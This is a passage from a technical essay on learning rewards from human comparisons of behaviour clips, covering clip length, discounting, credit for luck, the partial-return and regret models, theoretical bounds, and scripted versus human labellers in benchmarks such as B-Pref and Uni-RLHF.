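Making clips longer can also help human labellers, who spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true, so that labellers spent little time getting oriented. For Atari, they also found that the extra context in longer clips often made comparison easier.

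Knox and colleagues tested the effect of clip length on 30 simulated delivery maps, using clips of 1 to 20 random moves and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. Each preference model learned from labels it had generated. For each number of comparisons, they ranked the clip lengths by how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving, then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely this ranking followed length. τ is 1 if longer clips always do better and averages 0 for random orderings.

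| Model | Labels | Average rank correlation of length with success | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Noiseless | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return | Noisy | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret | Noiseless | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret | Noisy | 0.47 | 0.016 |

A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of an improvement. From their graphs, Knox and colleagues judged that longer clips helped the partial-return model a lot with noiseless labels and somewhat with noisy ones. For the regret model, the gain with noisy labels was too small to see.

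With 20-step clips and noiseless labels, the partial-return and regret models performed about equally well, and partial return was sometimes slightly ahead. At most shorter lengths, the regret model did better. Longer clips leave less of the future outside the sum, which probably helps the partial-return model. Twenty random moves on a small map will also often reach an ending, which supplies the early-ending clips that the partial-return model needs.

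The researchers expected a trade-off, because a label on a long clip covers more events but makes it harder to tell which of them mattered. In these tests, the wider coverage outweighed the difficulty. But the simulated labellers never lost track of a long clip, and the learner had few rewards to work out, so the best length could be much shorter than 20 steps when people judge video of a complex task.

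### A shortcut that no fixed length can settle

Longer clips help, but Knox and colleagues prove that no fixed clip length is enough for every task, even if labels are noiseless. Their counterexample, which has no chance events, extends the earlier garden hedge example, where single-step clips could not show whether to push through the hedge or walk round it.

In this example, pushing through the hedge takes one step and has a reward of −10, while walking round it takes four steps. If each walking step has a reward of −2, the walk totals −8 and is the better route. If each has a reward of −3, the walk totals −12 and pushing through is better. Although the best route differs, a noiseless judge who compares every possible pair of three-step clips gives the same labels in both cases. Three walking steps total −6 in the first case and −9 in the second, and both are higher than −10. The rest of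 the ranking is also the same, including clips that end early and clips in which the agent walks a little before pushing through.

Clips of four steps would settle this case because one clip could contain the whole walk, but a garden with a five-step walk would then cause the same problem. For any clip length, there is a task in which the decisive route is one step longer. Setting the reward after termination to zero fixes the offset but doesn't remove this difficulty.

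When labels are noisy, people's error rates contain the missing information. The table shows how often people would choose the walking clip over the hedge clip under the partial-return model.

| Steps in each clip | Walking costs 2 per step | Walking costs 3 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 99.91% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |

A learner would have to detect a difference of about six answers in ten thousand with one-step clips, but about one answer in four with three-step clips, which a modest number of labels could reveal. Longer clips also help because they bring the sums closer to the comparison that decides the route. At every length below four, however, the learner still depends on people's mistakes following the logistic curve. A 10% chance of random answers would shrink the one-step difference further and, if the learner didn't allow for it, distort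 the inferred rewards.

### One-step clips and the discount factor

We also can't learn from one-step comparisons how much the person cares about later rewards, however many we collect. Discounting starts with the second step of a clip, so it doesn't affect the sum of a one-step clip.

The discount factor γ can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 5 now and a reward of 10 three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward counts as 7.29, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.7, it counts as 3.43, so the agent should take the 5. A judge comparing single steps would prefer 10 to 5 and 5 to nothing with the same probabilities under either discount factor.

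If choices are noisy, two-step clips can distinguish between discount factors. Suppose one clip has rewards 5 and 0, and another has rewards 0 and 10. The model predicts that people choose the second clip 98% of the time if γ is 0.9 and 88% of the time if γ is 0.7. Regret depends on the discount factor even for a single step, because it includes the value of what follows.

In the proofs by Skalse and colleagues, the learner already has the right discount factor. In practice, engineers usually choose one themselves, and they can't tell from one-step labels whether it is wrong. For a language model that gives one answer and stops, the choice makes no difference because there is no later reward to discount. It would matter in a longer conversation, where asking a question now might lead to a better answer several turns later.

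## A safe choice and a gamble: how luck is credited

In the garden with the hedge, a long enough clip contains the whole walk, so it shows which route is better. When the outcome of an action depends on chance, there may be no clip long enough to show which action is better. Knox and colleagues prove this with an agent that makes a single choice. The safe action gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives 11 half the time and −10 the other half. After either action, the agent stays where it ends up and receives no further reward.

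The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If a win were worth 9 instead of 11, the average would be −0.5 and the agent should play safe. But a noiseless judge who compares sums gives the same answers in both cases. She prefers a win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to a loss, whether the win is worth 1 or 1,000, so a learner can't work out the best action from her labels, however many it gets.

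Longer clips don't show whether the win outweighs the loss, because every later step adds 0 to the sum. Clips that end early don't show this either, though they can determine the reward offset.

### Order and size

Economists distinguish ordinal utilities, which record only the order of someone's preferences, from cardinal utilities, which also record how the differences compare. As ordinal utilities for a loss, a safe outcome and a win, the numbers (−10, 0, 11), (−10, 0, 9) and (1, 2, 3) all describe the same preferences. As cardinal utilities, the first set also shows that moving from safe to win is worth 1.1 times as much as moving from loss to safe. As with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the ratio between two differences is not. The choice between a sure thing and a gamble depends on that ratio.

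John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to measure cardinal utility from choices. Offer someone the safe outcome for certain, or a gamble that wins with probability *p* and loses otherwise, and adjust *p* until she doesn't mind which she gets. If she maximises expected utility, then

$$u(\text{safe}) = p\,u(\text{win}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{loss})$$

With a win of 11 and a loss of 10, she is indifferent at *p* = 10/21, or about 0.48. With a win of 9 and the same loss, she is indifferent at *p* = 10/19, or about 0.53. The agent's gamble has *p* = 0.5, so she would accept it in the first case and decline it in the second.

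A clip of the gamble shows how it turned out, so the person judging the clips compares the safe outcome with a win or a loss. She is never asked whether she prefers the safe choice to the gamble itself.

Regret does take the odds into account, because it depends on an action's expected return. When a win is worth 11, the risky action has a regret of 0 and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. A judge who compares clips by regret without error therefore ranks a win and a loss equally, and puts both above the safe outcome. When a win is worth 9, she puts the safe outcome above both. Because her labels differ between the two cases, they reveal which action is best.

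The simpler formula for regret, which uses only the values of the first and last states and the rewards in between, doesn't have this property. With a win of 11, it gives a regret of −10.5 for the win, 0.5 for the safe outcome and 10.5 for the loss. Partial return ranks the outcomes in the same order, and Knox and colleagues point out that the simpler formula has the same weakness. A person's preferences can supply the missing information only if the person considers a losing gamble as good as a winning one.

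### What mistakes reveal, and when they stop

If people's choices are noisy, their mistakes can show how large the differences are. The table gives the partial-return model's predictions at the standard noise level.

| Comparison | Difference in sums | Answers that contradict the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Win of 11 or safe | 11 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Safe or loss of 10 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Win of 9 or safe | 9 | 1 in 8,000 |

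The learner only has to find out which mistake is rarer. If people choose the safe option over a winning gamble less often than they choose a losing gamble over the safe option, the agent should gamble. But these mistakes are so rare that the learner would need between 100,000 and 300,000 answers to each question before the difference in error rates exceeded two standard errors.

Suppose instead that 3,000 people choose between a win and the safe outcome. The chance that nobody contradicts the ranking is 95% if the win is worth 11 and 69% if it is worth 9. Without any contradictions, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always makes the answers slightly more probable. The learned gap then depends on when training stops or on how heavily the loss penalises large rewards.

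The problem is much smaller if the rewards are a tenth of the size. People would then contradict the ranking 25% of the time for a win of 1.1, 27% for a loss of 1 and 29% for a win of 0.9. About 4,000 answers to each question would be enough. Dividing the rewards by ten has the same effect as making the judge ten times as noisy, so in this example a noisier judge gives more informative answers.

That advantage depends on the kind of carelessness. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they contradict each ranking in the table about 5% of the time, whatever the size of the gap. A learner that doesn't allow for random answers will infer a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, for both the win and the loss, and so value the gamble the same as playing safe. A learner that does allow for them has to detect a 1-in-60,000 event when random answers contradict the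 ranking 1 time in 20.

### Tests on a small grid

Knox and colleagues studied this problem on simulated maps of 5 × 5 squares. Each map had one safe destination with a reward of 50 and one, two or seven risky squares. Entering a risky square ended the episode with an equal chance of a win or a loss. All other moves had a reward of −1. The learner received 3,000 comparisons between clips of three random moves each, labelled by a program that followed the same preference model as the learner. The table shows in how many of ten tasks the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

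| Win | Loss | Average of the gamble | Partial return, noiseless labels | Partial return, noisy labels | Regret, either kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first and third settings are easy tests. In the first, even a win is worth less than the safe destination, so the learner only needs to get the order of the rewards right. In the third, the gamble is worth 49.5 on average and the safe destination 50, so a learner that chooses the gamble loses only 0.5 on average.

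In both of the other settings, a win ranks highest, followed by the safe destination, an ordinary move, and a loss. The gaps between these are all so large that noisy labels almost never contradict the order. At a gap of 50, they would do so less than once in 10<sup>21</sup> comparisons. The labels about winning and losing are therefore practically identical in the two settings, although the agent should gamble in one and play safe in the other.

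With noisy labels, the partial-return learner failed in all ten tasks of one setting and succeeded in all ten of the other. A learner that always heads for the safe destination would produce that pattern, so the ten successes in the last row are not good evidence that noise supplied the missing sizes. With noiseless labels, the learner failed in both settings, as it would if, for example, it gambled from only some squares.

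The regret learner succeeded in every task. Its labels came from a program that had access to the odds and ranked a gamble the same whether it won or lost. The result supports using regret to label clips, but does not show whether people label them that way.

### A reward model that can't see the outcome

In these examples, the learner could give winning and losing separate rewards. Some reward models receive only the state and the action, so they have to give a gamble the same reward however it turns out.

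The following numbers are an illustration, not an experiment. A gamble has a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, and the alternative is a safe 0. The gamble is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 on average. People see how each gamble turned out and choose according to the partial-return model. They prefer a win to the safe outcome 73% of the time and practically never prefer a loss, so the gamble is chosen in

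$$0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0 \approx 0.66$$

of the comparisons. To match this rate, the fitted reward of the gamble has to exceed that of the safe action by log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.65. An agent trained on this reward will gamble every time.

The size of the loss hardly matters to the fit:

| Loss | Average worth of the gamble | Share choosing the gamble | Fitted advantage of the gamble |
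|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 68% | 0.78 |
| −10 | −0.1 | 66% | 0.65 |
| −100 | −9.1 | 66% | 0.65 |
| −10,000 | −999.1 | 66% | 0.65 |

When the stakes are small, the fitted advantage is close to the true average, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. Once a loss is bad enough that nobody prefers it, making it worse doesn't change the labels. Noiseless labels would make the error larger, because the gamble would win 90% of the comparisons and its fitted advantage would be 2.2.

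The fitted reward can just as easily undervalue a good gamble. A gamble with a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of −1 is worth 9.1 on average, but its fitted reward is 0.65 below that of playing safe.

Giving the reward model the next state as well removes most of the problem, because the learner can then fit the loss separately. The fitted loss doesn't have to be exact. If the win is worth 1, any loss worse than −9 makes the gamble's average reward negative. In longer clips, a reward model given only states and actions can also assign the penalty to a later state if the damage is still visible there.

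### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell analyse a broader version of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. It could be who answered, or something the person could see but the model couldn't, such as the outcome of a gamble.

They prove that if people compare all pairs of options equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another option. This score depends on how often an option wins, not by how much, which is why the loss of 100 had so little effect in the illustration.

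If random variation in worth has the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions the fitted ranking agrees with the ranking by average worth. A choice between a safe action and a gamble doesn't meet this requirement, because only the gamble's worth varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no learning method can recover the ranking by average worth in every case, even with unlimited comparisons.

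The test of the theory used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above is worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a coin flip. Every option is therefore worth its own number on average, so option 1 is the best.

Borda count ranks the options differently. Option 1 beats everything else if the coin comes up heads, but if it comes up tails, option 1 loses to nearly every option below 0.8 and ties with the rest. Counting a tie as half a win, it wins 55% of its comparisons, the same share as an option that pays a sure 0.45. An option just below 0.8 wins about 90%. In the experiment, the fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count, so an agent trained on them would choose an option just below 0.8.

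This rule has some merit when the hidden context is who answered, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, it could be dangerous to let the few people with the most extreme preferences decide. That argument doesn't apply to luck, because an agent that repeats the same gamble will get its average return, including the rare large losses.

As a remedy, they propose learning a range of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. They tried this on chatbot data in which some people had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that learned ranges and scored each answer by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time. For the gamble in the illustration, a wide range would be a useful warning, but we still couldn't tell from the labels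 whether the loss was 10 or 10,000.

### Repeating the gamble

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy argue that people can compare long trajectories instead of gambles, because the share of time a long trajectory spends in each state can serve as that state's probability.

Suppose the agent in the first example could gamble repeatedly. A clip with one win and one loss would sum to 1 if a win is worth 11, and to −1 if it is worth 9. A noiseless judge comparing this clip with two safe rounds would prefer the gambles in the first case and the safe rounds in the second. Two-step clips are enough because the odds are even. With odds of nine to one, a clip would need ten rounds to show wins and losses in the right proportion.

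Using clips with several rounds also helps a reward model that isn't given the outcome. In the illustration with a loss of 100, a clip of ten gambles avoids any loss only 35% of the time, so people would prefer ten safe rounds in about 65% of comparisons. The fitted reward of a gamble is then about −0.06 per round. This is far from the true average of −9.1, but it has the right sign, so the agent plays safe. The sign is right for all clips of seven rounds or more.

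In Knox and colleagues' example, however, the first outcome is final. No clip can contain both a win and a loss, so the proportion of wins in a clip can't reflect the odds of winning.

The alignment theorem in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* excludes such cases by assuming that the person imagines a future in which the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. This holds if the agent always reaches the same final state, but not if winning and losing have separate final states, because an agent that has lost stays in the losing state forever.

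Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by letting a clip run over several episodes. For example, the Atari games in the 2017 experiments restarted after a loss, so a long enough clip could have shown several attempts. People would then have to weigh one disaster against many small successes, which is harder than comparing two short clips but concerns the quantity that the agent needs.

### Guarantees when the model is right

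Theorists have worked out how well a learner can do if people follow the logistic formula exactly. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study a learner that runs two policies in each round and is told only which trajectory was better. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of *d* known features, which may describe the trajectory as a whole. The learner looks for the policy with the highest score averaged over all the ways luck could turn out.

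Pacchiano and colleagues bound the learner's total shortfall after *T* rounds, compared with always using the best policy. They call this shortfall regret, but it measures the learner's progress, not the quality of a clip. When the learner must also discover how the environment behaves, the part of the bound from learning people's preferences grows in proportion to κ*d*√*T*. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually handles gambles correctly.

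The catch is the factor κ, which measures how flat the logistic curve becomes at the largest scores that the theory allows. If *M* is the largest score, then

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{M} + e^{-M}$$

This is about 10 for *M* = 2, 22,000 for *M* = 10 and 60,000 for *M* = 11. The last two numbers also appear in the table of mistakes, as 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 60,000, because the curve is flat where people almost never contradict the ranking. If the score is a sum over steps, its possible range grows with the trajectory's length, so κ can grow exponentially.

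Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, consider a learner with a fixed set of *n* comparisons. For choices between single actions, their bound on the error in the fitted weights is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

with *M* now the largest possible reward. To keep this bound the same when *M* rises from 2 to 10, the learner would need about five million times as many comparisons. Bounds of this kind cover the worst case, and many tasks will be easier. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to whole trajectories that start in the same state, where the number of steps also enters the exponent. (The constant printed for trajectories lacks the growing exponential, which appears to be a slip, since the versions for single actions include it.)

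These results are consistent with the impossibility proof for noiseless labels, because the amount of data needed rises exponentially as the gaps grow and the labels become closer to noiseless.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an action that appears in few comparisons may win them by chance and get too high a fitted reward. An agent that picks the action with the highest fitted reward will tend to pick these overrated actions. They constructed a task with four actions in which this agent's expected shortfall never drops below 0.1, however many comparisons it has. If the agent instead marks down rarely compared actions, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of comparisons, *n*, grows.

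Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, extend the guarantees to a learner that can't observe the full state and has to estimate it with an imperfect model of the environment. More comparisons shrink one part of the error in the learned reward, but they don't remove the part that comes from mistakes in the model. This theory also assumes that people's choices follow the logistic formula.

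### Do people reward luck?

The partial-return model assumes that people give a lucky win full credit, while the regret model assumes that they ignore luck. Some psychological evidence supports the first assumption. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies of what they called outcome bias. They described medical decisions and money gambles to students, giving them all the information the decision maker had. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well, even though those who gave an opinion felt that outcomes shouldn't count.

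Baron and Hershey asked students to judge decisions. Labellers usually answer a looser question, such as which clip is better, so outcomes may well influence them more. Christiano and colleagues even told their contractors to choose the clip in which better things happen.

The delivery game can't test whether people credit luck, because nothing in it depends on chance. Its results show that people consider where a clip ends, which is compatible with either answer. For people who judge outcomes but also look ahead, Knox and colleagues suggest the simpler regret formula, which counts good and bad luck along with the value of the last state.

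A learner that assumes the wrong kind of judgement can make serious mistakes. Suppose people reward luck but the learner assumes they judge by regret. A gamble has the same regret whether it wins or loses, so the learner has the same problem as the reward model that can't see the outcome. If the gamble has a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −100, the learner will conclude from single-step clips that it is the better decision by 0.65. The regret model's perfect results on the grid depended on labellers who don't reward luck at all.

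Suppose people judge decisions and the learner assumes partial return. In the first example, with a win of 11, people rank a win and a loss equally and prefer both to playing safe. The learner gives the win and the loss the same reward, 0.5 above the safe outcome, and the agent correctly gambles. But if the chance of winning later drops to 40%, the gamble is worth 4.4 − 6 = −1.6 on average, while its learned reward is still 0.5 above that of the safe outcome.

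A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that no learner could avoid this with labels based on regret alone. Regret is computed from expected returns, which depend only on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes and so don't determine the individual rewards. At even odds, a gamble that yields 11 or −10 has the same average as one that yields 1 or 0, so a learner can't distinguish them from regret labels. But at a 40% chance of winning, the first gamble is worth −1.6 and the second 0.4. Labels based on outcomes could in principle distinguish the two, since −10 is worse than the safe outcome and 0 ties with it.

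## Scripted teachers: benchmarks labelled by the true reward

In much of the research on learning from comparisons, a scripted teacher, rather than a person, labels the clips by their true summed reward. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside human contractors in 2017, and many later papers used only a scripted teacher.

### Why researchers use a program

Researchers use scripted teachers mainly to save human time. An agent that learns while people label its behaviour produces different clips in every run, so each run needs new answers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) allowed up to 20,000 comparisons per run on some tasks and repeated each experiment ten times. At four seconds per answer, roughly what the 2017 contractors needed, testing one method on one task would take about 220 hours of human work. A program answers at once, and other researchers can repeat the experiment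 with exactly the same teacher.

Some tasks also need expert judges. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests agents that set insulin doses and pandemic lockdowns, and using human experts as labellers would have made its experiments too expensive.

A scripted teacher also lets researchers measure how much true reward the trained agent earns, which they can't do with a human teacher because the person's reward function is unknown. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, where they froze a learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. In a running task, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of questions raised its own true return but lowered that of the new agents. Clips from the well-practised agents showed mostly good running, so the reward model may have learned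 too little about how to get from bad running to good.

The labels in that experiment came from the partial-return formula, so the failure can't be due to a mismatch between the formula and the labeller, as it could have been with human labels.

### How B-Pref imitates imperfect people

Earlier experiments mostly used a perfect teacher that always picked the greater sum. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and built a teacher with adjustable faults. For clips of *H* steps, its basic formula is

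$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^A\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^A\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^B\big)}$$

The rationality constant β is the inverse temperature. The γ in this formula is a recency weight, which imitates someone who remembers the end of a clip best. The last step has a weight of 1, the step before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on back to the start. Ordinary discounting instead gives the first step the most weight. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight.

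The teacher handles each pair of clips as follows:

1. If both sums are below a threshold δ<sub>skip</sub>, it discards the pair, like a person who sees nothing worth choosing.
2. If the sums differ by less than a threshold δ<sub>equal</sub>, it reports a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws a preference from the formula.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that preference, as if by accident.

The benchmark changes one setting at a time:

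| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε and both thresholds 0 | Always picks the greater sum |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses by the logistic formula |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | δ<sub>skip</sub> above 0 | Discards pairs of poor clips |
| Equal | δ<sub>equal</sub> above 0 | Reports a tie when the sums are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives later steps more weight |

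The two thresholds rise as the agent improves. Each is a tenth of the total reward the agent currently gets, on average, over as many steps as the clip has. If the agent averages 0.5 per step, for example, both thresholds are 2.5 for 50-step clips.

### Scores under the six teachers

The benchmark has two walking tasks, one with a simulated two-legged robot and one with a simulated four-legged robot, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. All four have dense rewards, meaning the agent receives informative rewards throughout the episode and not only on success. The clips last 50 steps in the walking tasks and 25 in the arm tasks.

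Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their version of the 2017 method that uses a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. For walking, they divided each agent's true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that the agent trained on comparisons did equally well. For the arm, they used the success rate. They reported the average of the middle half of the ten runs, which limits the effect of unusually good or bad runs.

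PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, by a large margin with the robot arm. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that can pick the worse clip as the better one. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal led to better walking than Oracle, so forcing a choice between similar or equally poor clips can make the learned behaviour worse.

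The researchers also tried the remedy from 2017, which allows for a 10% chance of a random answer, on the two-legged robot with the Mistake teacher. It barely helped. Random answers are right half the time, so that allowance covers only 5% wrong answers, while the Mistake teacher gives 10%.

### Labels from the learner's own formula

In B-Pref, the scripted teacher chooses between clips by summed reward, just as the learner assumes. A high score on the benchmark therefore can't show that people choose this way.

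A low score also can't rule out that people prefer the clip with the greater summed reward. The Stoc teacher follows the learner's formula exactly, including its logistic curve and noise level, yet it is one of the two teachers that most often led to poor results. The agents did better with Oracle, whose answers lack the randomness that the formula assumes. So the scores depend heavily on how noisy the labels are, even when the learner models that noise correctly.

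The circularity is only partial, because the learner has no information about which fault its teacher has. With the Myopic teacher, for example, it fits an unweighted sum of rewards to labels based on a weighted sum. B-Pref can therefore test whether a method copes with careless answers or uneven attention within a clip. But none of the faults makes the labels reflect anything outside the clip.

Suppose the corridor gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. In clip A, the agent walks from 5 steps away to 3, and in clip B, it walks from 3 steps away to 5. Both sums are 0. Once the agent has earned some reward and the thresholds are above zero, Equal reports a tie and Skip discards the pair. The other four teachers pick a clip arbitrarily. Even Myopic, which gives the most weight to the end of the clip, uses only the rewards there, not the agent's position.

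Varying the teachers doesn't change this. Xue and colleagues gave each of their hundred simulated teachers a β of 1, 5 or infinity, a γ between 0.8 and 1, and a mistake rate of up to 20%. All hundred worked from the true rewards inside the clips, so none was built to prefer the agent that approaches the goal. By contrast, people's choices in the delivery game depended on where a clip ended.

Scores on scripted labels also don't reveal which formula describes people best. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual ratio with

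$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{R_A}{R_A + R_B}$$

and kept all rewards positive. With 500 scripted labels, this change alone raised the success rate from 10% to 37% on a button-pressing task and from 50% to 77% on turning a dial. The teacher always picked the greater sum unless the two were close, so neither formula described its choices exactly. Choi and colleagues suggest that the new formula helps because it widens the gaps between rewards at the top of the scale. That makes it a better training tool, but it doesn't tell us whether people choose by the ratio of two sums.

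### When most clips earn nothing

Lee and colleagues left out sparse rewards, which an agent receives only at rare moments, because they make exploration harder and would have complicated the benchmark. They also make a scripted teacher's labels much less useful. If the teacher compares random clips, the share of pairs in which both sums are zero depends on how many clips contain a reward:

| Clips that contain a reward | Pairs in which both clips sum to zero |
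|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% |

At 5%, the two clips differ in total reward in fewer than a hundred of every thousand comparisons. The teacher reports a tie in the rest, even if one agent is a step from the goal and the other is walking away from it.

These ties are correct. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, steps towards it earn nothing, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle discover that they lead to the reward. A tie also teaches the learner something, because the loss is lowest when the two predicted sums are equal. Christiano and colleagues made this point about Atari in a footnote, provided ties aren't too common.

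Lee and colleagues found some support for this on the four-legged robot. When the learner asked about the pairs it was most uncertain about, the Equal teacher declared more ties than it did under other ways of choosing questions, but the robot also walked better. But those rewards were dense, so a tie meant that two clips had earned similar amounts. With sparse rewards, most ties occur because neither clip earned anything, so each additional tie adds little information.

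In *B-Pref*, the Oracle's tie threshold is zero, so it can't label two clips as tied even when their summed rewards are equal. With sparse rewards, most of its labels would be arbitrary, but the learner would treat them as real preferences.

A high threshold causes the opposite problem. For 25-step clips of robot-arm tasks, Choi and colleagues recorded a tie unless the sums differed by more than 12.5, an average of 0.5 per step. Their own method places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with clips already there, so it relies on fine distinctions and did better with a lower threshold. When they doubled the threshold to 25, it lost its advantage over ordinary paired comparisons on one of the tasks, so a benchmark's tie rule can affect which method looks best.

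### The same tasks with human labels

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained agents on human and scripted labels for twelve tasks. In four of them, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and receives a reward only when it is close to the goal. The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings, so people had to label the clips only once. This took at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the others. Saving people's time is therefore a much weaker reason to use a script here than in B-Pref.

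The standard model in the experiment adds up the rewards for each state and action in a clip. In the new model, the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened earlier in the clip, and some steps count more than others. The table gives average scores. For the maze and locomotion tasks, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. Robot-arm scores are success rates.

| Tasks | Trained on the true reward | Standard model, scripted → human labels | New model, scripted → human labels |
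|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 59 | 26 → 20 | 50 → 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 80 → 62 | 80 → 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 77 → 73 | 78 → 75 |

The standard model's average score is lower with human labels than with scripted ones in all three groups, as one would expect if people don't choose by summed reward. But human answers may also be noisier, and the difference varies widely between tasks. On one hopping dataset, the model scored 63 with scripted labels and 12 with human ones, but on one maze dataset it scored 4 with scripted labels and 19 with human ones.

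The new model's success in the maze is weak evidence about how people judge, because it also did much better than the standard model with scripted labels, which do follow summed reward. In hopping and walking, the new model did better only with human labels. That fits the idea that it describes people better, but we can't tell whether the advantage came from its memory of earlier steps or its unequal weights.

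Kim and colleagues report that the script and people often disagreed on all the tasks they checked. In one maze example, the script picked a robot that was nearer the goal but had flipped over, while the person chose the one still on its feet. In a walking example, the script did not account for a fall. Flipping and falling affect what the robot can do next, so people may have been thinking ahead. Or they may just have disliked seeing the robot fall.

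The instructions encouraged such judgements by telling labellers to mark down a walking robot that was about to fall, even if it had covered more ground, and a maze robot that was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer. The 2017 instructions, by contrast, had asked contractors to ignore anything outside the clip. The labellers here were also the researchers, who knew the tasks well. The disagreement shows that a script is a poor substitute for these labellers, but it doesn't show how people judge without guidance.

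Human labels don't always lead to worse agents than scripted ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) repeated its experiments with scripted labels and found similar results for two methods, but a third did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. It concludes that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

### Labels from a hundred crowd workers

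Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about a hundred people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning, showed them five worked examples per task, and discarded labels from anyone who disagreed too often with experts on test questions. In a trial on a driving task, these measures brought agreement with the experts to 98%.

The table compares average scores for the standard model when three common offline algorithms trained the agents.

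| Algorithm | Locomotion, scripted → human labels | Maze, scripted → human labels |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 74 → 73 | 59 → 56 |
| CQL | 51 → 50 | 29 → 37 |
| TD3BC | 75 → 52 | 28 → 24 |

Replacing scripted labels with human ones hardly affects IQL's performance but lowers TD3BC's locomotion score by 23 points, although both algorithms learned from the same human labels. A single comparison of scripted and human labels can therefore reflect the training algorithm as much as the labels.

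In each of five Atari games, human labels led to higher average scores than scripted ones. The gap was tiny in Pong and small in Boxing and Enduro, and each average covers only three runs. The difference was clearest in Breakout, where the average was 33.5 points with human labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple reward leaves out. Ties may also have contributed, since a Breakout player scores only when the ball hits a brick. If neither clip contains a hit, a script can't rank them, but a person can see whether the paddle is about to miss the ball.

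For three driving tasks, the researchers wrote a reward function with eight factors. Agents trained on this reward succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 71% for human labels. On left turns, agents succeeded 70% of the time when trained with human labels and 53% when trained on the hand-written reward.

The locomotion scores use the same reward that the script adds up. This gives the script an advantage over people, because any preference of theirs that differs from the reward counts as an error. The driving results are scored by success. If the written reward is only a rough version of the goal, people's labels can differ from it and still train a better driver.

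### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

Many of these comparisons use D4RL, a popular collection of recordings for offline learning. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic about actions that don't appear in the recordings, because they can't test those actions. An agent trained this way stays close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is good, the agent will do well almost regardless of the reward.

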